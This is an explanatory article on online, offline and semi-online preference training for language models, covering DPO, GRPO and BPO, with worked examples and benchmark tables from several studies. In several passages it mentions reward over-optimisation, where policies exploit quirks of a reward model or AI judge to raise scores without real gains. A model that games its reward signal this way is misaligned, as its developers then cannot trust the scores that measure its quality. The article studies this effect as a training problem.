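# Online and offline preference training, and the automation of fresh preference data between rounds

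## What is preference training, and what makes it online or offline?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model to favour the answers people prefer. In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, but it will often continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations then teaches it to answer, but doesn't settle which of the many possible answers it should give. Developers could pay experts to write more examples, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to collect judgements about which of two answers is better.

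For some requests, about the only feedback people can give is which response they prefer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems are passable and there is no correct answer, but most readers will like one better. The method in the book's title, usually shortened to RLHF, is the best-known form of preference training and became famous with ChatGPT. Early recipes used modest amounts of data. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts to learn what people preferred and another 31,000 to train the model on those preferences.

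### From comparisons to a reward

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The label gives the winner and (usually) nothing about how close the contest was. To get from many such verdicts to something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

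$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these chances. The model is crude because it puts everyone's taste on a single scale. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that assuming uniform preferences can skew training towards the majority of annotators. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well.

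A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it on preference pairs to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. They commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The trained model is useful because it can score any response to any prompt, but its scores can be unreliable for responses unlike those the annotators compared.

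The obvious next move is to train the policy (the field's word, borrowed from reinforcement learning, for the language model in training) to produce whatever scores highest. Developers almost never do quite that. They maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

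The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, the usual result is over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. These models train largely on problems with checkable answers, and Lambert notes that their reward functions are less prone to over-optimisation.

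### Direct Preference Optimization

Optimizing that objective used to require reinforcement learning, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which generates and scores responses throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. Its derivation takes three steps.

It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

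$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by an exponential in its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy. Define the log-ratio of a response under a policy $\pi$ as the gap between two log-probabilities, $\ell_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then

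$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt counts there, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

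Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights. The first log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Multiplied by $\beta$, each log-ratio serves as what Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. The expectation averages over the pairs in the dataset.

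For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training on one pair, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1. The policy then makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected response about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the implied probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. The loss has fallen from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, so both log-ratios were 0 and the probability was 0.5. If the annotator had picked the other response, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss 0.854.

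DPO's gradient raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\beta$ times the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong order. For the same pair, that probability is now 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy already orders confidently contribute very little. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.554 even though the chosen response had become less likely. This is one of the ways DPO can go wrong on fixed data.

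The DPO formula doesn't depend on where the two responses came from. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, developers sample pairs from the reference model, have people label them, and then train on the finished dataset, though they note that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this flexibility among DPO's advantages because it allows training on another model's responses. It also allows training on responses the policy has just generated.

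Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses reinforcement learning and works from scores instead of pairs. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the policy, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so training makes the top response more likely and the bottom one less likely, and does not push the middle two either way. The standard version also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. PPO instead compares against the estimate of a second network, the value model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, that network is usually about as large as the policy, so omitting it saves much memory and computation. GRPO still needs a supply of newly generated responses.

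### How often the generator catches up

Lanchantin and colleagues reduce the difference between offline and online training to one number. In their set-up one group of processors trains the policy and another runs a copy of it, the generator, to produce responses. Every $s$ training steps they copy the latest weights across. With DPO as the loss, the loop looks like this:

```
policy    = supervised starting model
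reference = frozen copy of policy
generator = copy of policy

for step = 1, 2, 3, ...
    x                = draw a prompt
    y1, y2           = sample two responses to x from generator
    chosen, rejected = labeller compares y1 and y2
    policy           = one DPO update on (x, chosen, rejected), given reference
    if step is a multiple of s:
        generator = copy of policy
```

With $s = 1$, every response comes from the newest version of the policy, and training is online. With $s = \infty$, the generator never changes, so the developers could produce and label every pair before training begins, which is offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues call anything in between semi-online. They tried values of 5, 10 and 100, and offline training performed much worse than all three. With $s = 10$, a run of 1,500 steps refreshes the generator 150 times. Iterative training is closer to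 offline training, because the developers train on a whole dataset before generating new responses with the resulting model and starting over.

During a longer interval the generator stays fixed, so many machines can produce responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. The stronger reason for long intervals is that people label slowly, whereas a reward model can score responses as fast as they arrive. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, observe that most preference datasets stay fixed throughout training because human comparisons are costly and complicated to collect. They run the loop at $s = 1$ by replacing the human labeller with an AI judge, a large language model prompted to pick the better response.

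Offline runs can differ greatly in how useful their data is, which a single value of $s$ doesn't show. Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps between the stored responses and the policy. One exists before training starts, when some other model produced the responses, and the other opens gradually as the policy changes. In the loop above, the initial gap is zero because the generator starts as a copy of the policy. A team that downloads a public dataset may face a large one. Rafailov and colleagues suggest narrowing it by first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses. Another option is to use data generated close to the starting policy, which in effect copies the first stage of an online run. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports better offline results from such data.

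The term "on-policy" is used even more loosely. In the strict sense, training is on-policy when every response the labeller scores comes from exactly the weights that the update will change. The theory behind methods such as GRPO assumes this. Lambert describes perfect synchronisation as technically impossible, and even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Some developers depart from the strict sense on purpose. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new responses while the trainer is still learning from earlier ones. This is online because new responses keep arriving, but off-policy because they come from slightly old weights.

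The loose sense of "on-policy" is common in discussions of DPO datasets. Lambert explains that for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, "on-policy" preference data meant that some of the responses came from the model being fine-tuned, mixed into a larger pool from other models. In industry the term can also cover responses from a closely related checkpoint. None of this data is on-policy in the strict sense, but it may still be much closer to the policy than a dataset downloaded from elsewhere. So when a company describes its data as on-policy, it is worth finding out which model produced the responses, and when.

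### Fresh responses, fresh labels, fresh prompts

The interval $s$ measures only the age of the responses. Two other inputs to the loop, the labeller and the list of prompts, can also go out of date, and refreshing the generator does not update them.

Take the labeller first. Suppose annotators compare answers from a model that writes short, plain paragraphs, and a reward model learns from their choices. A thousand steps later the policy has drifted into long answers full of confident citations. The reward model will still give each one a score, but no annotator ever compared answers like these, and nothing in its training data bears on whether the citations are real. Its weights have not changed at all. It has aged because the policy has moved. Guo and colleagues make this point against methods that pair DPO with a reward model: the responses come from the current policy, but the reward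 model learned from an older model's responses, so the mismatch has only shifted from the policy's training data to the labeller's. (The KL penalty helps here by slowing the drift, at the price of slowing the improvement too.)

Because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that continues training the reward model on the policy's latest samples, mixing in 10% of the historical data. The current policy then becomes the new reference model, and training continues. An AI judge avoids the particular mismatch that Guo and colleagues describe, since it wasn't trained on an earlier policy's pairs. Developers can redirect it by rewriting its instructions, but its knowledge and blind spots stay fixed.

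Prompts get much less attention. For their chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and trained on them for 1,500 steps, so they had to reuse prompts. They labelled the responses with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which they left unchanged. Even at $s = 1$, only the responses were new, so any gain from a smaller $s$ came from fresh responses alone. This makes the comparison clean, but the experiments don't test what happens when users start asking for things outside the prompt list, or when the policy learns to exploit a weakness in the reward model that only new comparisons would expose.

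| Arrangement | Responses | Labeller's knowledge | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | Stale | Stale | Fixed |
| Online DPO or GRPO with a frozen reward model, as in Lanchantin and colleagues | Fresh | Ageing | Fixed |
| Iterative GRPO, as in *DeepSeekMath* | Fresh | Renewed between iterations | Fixed |
| Online DPO with an AI judge, as in Guo and colleagues | Fresh | Fixed, but not tied to an older policy's responses | Fixed |
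| A round of new human comparisons on new prompts | Fresh when the round begins | Fresh | Fresh |

The method in the bottom row is expensive. Guo and colleagues reject human labelling inside the training loop as prohibitively expensive, so a company that wants new human judgements has to gather them in batches between rounds of training. As soon as training resumes, the model starts to change, and the responses in the latest batch become less representative of what it would now write.

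## How much does training on fresh responses help?

The harm from that ageing is hard to measure cleanly because many comparisons set offline DPO against an online method that also has a different loss, different prompts or a better labeller, any of which could account for the result. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to isolating the age of the responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Within each task, they kept the prompts and the labeller the same and mainly varied the refresh interval $s$. They also ran GRPO at $s = 1$ to see whether the loss mattered.

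### The same prompts and labeller, at different intervals

For maths problems, the labeller was a program that checked the model's final answer against a reference answer. The chosen response was a random correct attempt, and the rejected response was a random incorrect one. Training skipped any problem where the attempts were all right or all wrong. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on three sets of test problems, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

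| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO raised the Math500 score by 11.3 points, compared with 6.3 for offline DPO. Refreshing the generator every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. The bottom four rows differ by less than two points on Math500, where the standard error is a little over one point, so I would not draw conclusions from their order.

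For chat, the labeller was the frozen Athene reward model. Both benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use an AI judge to compare the model's answers with a baseline model's. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Lanchantin and colleagues ran each benchmark with two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
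|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh responses (online DPO) produced roughly twice the improvement of offline DPO in six of the seven columns of the two tables. In the seventh, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, online DPO gained 30.8 points and offline DPO gained 7.4.

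Very little of this gain required a refresh at every step. With $s = 10$, DPO achieved more than 90% of the gain from offline to online in three of the four chat columns. In the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, it achieved only 39%, but $s = 5$ achieved 95%. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried $s = 100$ on chat and found it too unstable. One pass through their 1,000 prompts takes about 32 steps, so the generator would have stayed the same for three passes.

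The chat scores probably overstate the improvement. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher, and Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted reward. After online training on chat prompts alone, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. Yet its Math500 score had dropped from 47.4 to 35.0, while the larger model scored 67.2. The small model had probably become very good at the kind of answer that reward models and AI judges score highly, rather than a better assistant than the larger model. Training on maths and chat prompts together avoided the drop in maths, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

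### One extra round at the same labelling cost

Even at $s = 10$, annotators would have to label a new batch every ten steps, which would be impractical for any company. Some of the online advantage could come from having more labels. Online DPO went through the 1,000 chat prompts about 47 times and labelled new responses each time, while an offline run with one stored pair per prompt would reuse the same 1,000 pairs on every pass.

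Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, dealt with both problems by fixing the total number of labels and varying only the number of phases in which they collected them, which they call the annotation frequency, $F$. In a run with $T$ training steps and a budget of $N$ pairs, the current policy generates $N/F$ new pairs every $T/F$ steps, the labeller compares the two responses in each pair, and training uses each pair once.

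The runs on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, had 600 steps of 16 pairs each, or 9,600 pairs. With $F = 1$, the starting model generates all 9,600 before training begins, which is offline training. With $F = 2$, it generates 4,800, and the half-trained policy generates the other 4,800 at step 300. With $F = 600$, the current policy generates 16 new pairs at every step. A second set of runs used Anthropic Helpfulness, a dataset of requests to an AI assistant. The policy was Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and the score is how often its answer beat a human-written reference text.

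| Training, with the same number of labels | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One phase (offline DPO) | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two phases, reference model refreshed (BPO) | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| New pairs at every step, reference model refreshed (BPO) | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| New pairs at every step, reference model fixed (online DPO) | 77.2% | 90.6% |

One extra phase gave about half the benefit of labelling at every step (8.2 of 17.5 points on TL;DR and 6.9 of 11.3 on Helpfulness). This is the published experiment closest to what a company does when it pauses training, collects a second batch of comparisons and resumes.

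Fresh responses can't take all the credit, though. BPO also changes the reference model. Ordinary online DPO penalises movement away from the original supervised model throughout, whereas BPO replaces the reference at each phase with the model that generated the latest responses. The last row of the table separates the two changes. On TL;DR, online DPO with a fixed reference gained only 5.2 points over offline DPO even with new pairs at every step, so the refreshed reference must have supplied a good part of the 8.2. On Helpfulness, online DPO with a fixed reference gained 8.4 points, so there fresh responses could explain the whole improvement. (The offline Helpfulness score also varied a lot between the three repeats, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.)

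Fresh responses with a fixed reference had a fairly consistent advantage. Xu, Li and colleagues compared offline and online versions of DPO and two other losses that train on pairs, IPO and SLiC, on TL;DR, Helpfulness and a set of prompts about harmful requests. The online version had the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was SLiC on harmful requests, where the online version scored 91.8% and the offline version 95.1%, but the online score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

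A weakness of the design is that the same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates. A policy that learned to exploit a quirk of that model would score higher even if its responses were no better. The experiment shows that a second phase raises a policy's score under that reward model, but it doesn't show whether readers would notice a difference.

### What human raters preferred

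Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with online and offline versions of the same loss. They chose the best checkpoint of each and had three human raters score the responses from 1 to 5. On TL;DR, the online DPO response won 63.7% of the comparisons and the offline response won 7.7%, and the rest were ties. The online version also won on Helpfulness, by 58.6% to 20.2%, and on Anthropic Harmlessness, which covers harmful requests, by 60.3% to 3.8%. Online responses scored between half a point and 0.84 points higher on average than offline ones, depending on the task.

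The other loss functions gave similar results on TL;DR. Against its offline version, online IPO won 64.8% of comparisons and lost 3.7%, while online SLiC won 71.4% and lost 1.6%. Averaged over the three loss functions, the online version won about two-thirds of the time.

These are the best available evidence that people can tell the difference. They are much weaker evidence that fresh responses caused it, because the labeller changed as well. The offline runs learned from stored human labels, while the online runs learned from the choices of PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the policy. PaLM 2-L may have labelled more consistently than the human annotators, which would have given online training an advantage even if its responses had been no fresher. The stored responses also often came from other models, so they differed from the policy's own responses from the start, in addition to the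 gap that develops as the policy changes during training.

### Comparisons from 2024

Much of the early argument was about whether DPO could replace PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons and scored the results with a reward model kept out of training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO on the model's own responses 0.678 and PPO 0.718. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO and lost 30%, and it won 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO and lost 28%.

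On code, fresh responses were not enough to make DPO work, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO. In later maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO matched GRPO, which suggests that the failure on code came from something in the set-up rather than a general limit of the DPO loss.

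PPO's results also depended heavily on implementation. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the first version of PPO solved 18.0%, less than half as many as the supervised model. Normalising the training signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised that to 44.4%. Iterative DPO solved 34.2%, which was better than the first version of PPO but worse than the improved one.

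PPO trains on fresh responses, but it also differs from DPO in its loss and its use of a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two across many datasets and also varied the reward model and the training prompts. Developers can use such a comparison to choose a recipe, but they can't use it to measure how much fresh responses help on their own.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* avoided this problem by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The experimenters first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human preferences, and relabelled four public datasets with it. The offline arm trained directly on those labels. The online arm used them to train a smaller preference model, which then compared fresh responses from the policy. Both arms therefore started with the same preference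 information. The golden model also judged the results.

Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. The setup somewhat favoured offline training, which was tried with several sets of hyperparameters while online training used one fixed set. The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

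### Newer results and a counter-example

Later studies mostly agree that training on fresh responses helps. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), every online method except PPO levelled off above offline DPO when GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) develops that paper's training method further and reports that online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC needed many more training epochs than the method did.

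*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports the most careful of the 2026 comparisons. Both arms trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and started from the same preference data. The iterative arm used this data to train a reward model once, then ran three rounds of generating responses, labelling them and training with DPO, each on a different third of the prompts. A separate, larger reward model stood in for true preferences.

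Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%. Iterative DPO scored 41.2% after the first round, 61.8% after the second and 72.7% after the third, so it overtook offline DPO only in the last round. This result is less favourable to a second phase than the one in BPO, likely because BPO's labeller agreed perfectly with the examiner, while the labeller here was an imperfect model trained on limited data. The iterative run also took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO.

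Zhang and colleagues then tried an offline variant that used only the old responses but learned from the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels. It reached 68.0%, about halfway between offline and iterative DPO.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared offline DPO with a version of GRPO on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, training on the school-level maths problems of GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, GRPO was slightly behind, 32.5% to 34.0%. The lead at 1.5 billion did not carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where the models from five training methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. The two methods differ in their loss as well as in the freshness of their responses, so the nine-point lead does not isolate the effect of either. Two other online variants did much worse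 than DPO, and one of them left the model almost unable to answer.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where fresh responses did not help. The experiment trained EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks, and the same external reward model labelled the responses in both arms. Offline DPO raised the average score by roughly 0.6 within 200 steps and held it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper explains that online training kept pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model overvalued. Both effects are small, and the experiment covers only one model in one language.

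These newer studies don't show what happens at the scale of current products. Li ran no online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the offline method that had been the worst became the best at 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues went no higher than 2.8 billion in their controlled comparison, and *CroCo* used a 9-billion-parameter model. None of the experiments tests how often to refresh the responses of a large reasoning model, which needs a lot of compute to generate each response.

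### Fresh responses with an old labeller

A new round of human comparisons gives a company new judgements as well as new responses, but the experiments above mostly measure the benefit of the new responses alone. Xu, Li and colleagues kept one reward model throughout, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for chat, and Guo and colleagues kept one AI judge. Zhang and colleagues trained their labeller on the original data and didn't update it between rounds. Models also evaluated the results on chat and summarisation, apart from Guo and colleagues' human raters. The prompts also came from fixed lists, a limitation that Meta's live test of fresh prompts addresses.

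New human labels could make a round more effective than these figures suggest. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, the preference model that labelled the online responses became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Developers could correct this by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, but none of the online runs included them.

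Human annotators could also make fresh data less useful, because they disagree and make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels flipped at random. At a flip rate of 30%, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. At 45%, which is close to random labelling, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO to 11.3%, and the iterative runs got worse with every round. The flips were in the original data, and a labeller trained on that data repeated the errors on each new batch. Independent mistakes by annotators in a new round would not compound in the same way, but they would still reduce the gain.

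None of these studies ran the direct test. Researchers would generate one new batch of responses from a partly trained policy, then train one copy of the policy on the old reward model's labels for that batch and another copy on human labels. Human raters would then compare the two resulting models.

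## Why do fresh responses help, and when is old data enough?

Researchers disagree about why fresh responses help, and the reason determines what a company has to pay for. The company must keep sampling from the current policy if the benefit comes from detecting changes in what that policy writes. But if most of the benefit comes from having a good reward model, preference pairs the company already has may provide much of it.

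### Responses that the stored pairs leave out

A preference pair records which of two responses is better, but nothing about any other response. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so if training lowers the pair's combined probability, the total probability of the other responses must rise.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beat B, and $\beta = 1$. Here are two policies that training could produce:

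| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C takes over | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.189 | 0.96 |
| A gains from B | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.189 | 0.19 |

When C takes over, the log-ratio is log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for A and log(0.05/0.4) = −2.08 for B. The margin is 1.57, which gives the loss of 0.189. A is now six times as likely as B, up from 1.25 times, so the policy fits the annotator's choice well. But A has become less likely, and the model answers with C about two-thirds of the time, although nobody judged C. The policy in the bottom row also makes A six times as likely as B, so its DPO loss is the same.

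Fresh sampling would show whether C is a good or bad answer. If the policy has shifted much of its probability to C, a pair of new responses will compare C with A or B nearly half the time, up from 18% under the reference model. If C is a bad answer, the labeller will reject it. A new pair in which A beats C has a loss of 2.47 under this policy, so the next updates will sharply reduce C's probability. If C is a good answer, the labeller will prefer it, and the shift toward C was an improvement.

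The takeover is possible under the DPO loss but not inevitable. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. Their probabilities would be about 0.79, 0.13 and 0.07 when the loss reached 0.189. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every response, so if A and B share most of their words, lowering B's probability can also lower A's.

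In preference displacement, the chosen response loses probability during training, and responses outside the pair gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply increase the probability of "Yes". It also reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

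Displacement can also be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, built a toy problem with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Because the responses shared features, training generalised correctly to one that no comparison included. With a real model, developers can't count on the displaced probability moving to good responses.

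Song and colleagues also make the coverage argument precise, using the largest value that the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ can take. For C the ratio can't exceed 10, because C started at 0.1, but for a response that the reference model writes one time in a million it can reach a million. They prove that DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every possible policy, a condition they call global coverage. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

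The requirements differ because online training measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. A policy that drifts towards C therefore gets a larger penalty, 0.96 instead of 0.19 in the table (times $\beta$). DPO applies its penalty only through the stored pairs. In the extreme case Song and colleagues use in their proof, the reference model gives the third response zero probability, so a policy can fit the first two almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence.

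If this weak penalty is the problem, fresh responses should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which keeps DPO's stored pairs and samples new responses only to measure the KL divergence. On TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The fresh responses required computing time but no labelling. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so the weak penalty explains only part of the gap.

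Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the weakness to the DPO loss itself. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term rewards a larger gap between the two responses, and the squared term limits that gap. If the current policy generated both responses, the squared term pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as the KL penalty. If the reference model generated them, this is true only while the policy and the reference model are nearly identical. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the squared term restrains it only on the kinds of response that the reference model tends to generate,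 and begins to lower the probability of both responses in the pair.

Fresh sampling would not fix every problem with DPO. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that DPO and similar losses can't improve the policy on the prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on those where the reference model is ideal. Almost any set of preferences lets training reduce the loss by moving the policy away from the reference model. The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, so the harm doesn't come from using another model's data.

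### Judging may be easier than writing

In many experiments that favour online training, the reward model learns from the stored pairs and then labels the fresh responses. Those labels can't contain any information about human preferences that wasn't already in the pairs, so it is puzzling that online training does better. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training reach equally good policies under ideal conditions. The main conditions are that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and that training finds the exact optimum.

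They then tested whether the gap remained when the two methods were as similar as possible. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR, used the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters for both methods, and started the policies and reward models from the same checkpoint. For online training, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. A batch of these new pairs also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

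Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this result. One was that extra pairs make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. Another was that reward models make better use of varied data from many sources. To test this, they replaced the dataset with responses from the supervised model alone and had GPT-4o choose the winners. The extra online batch still improved the offline DPO policy.

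Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a policy trained with DPO has to express the same judgement through the probability of each successive word. The right probability depends on everything that could follow.

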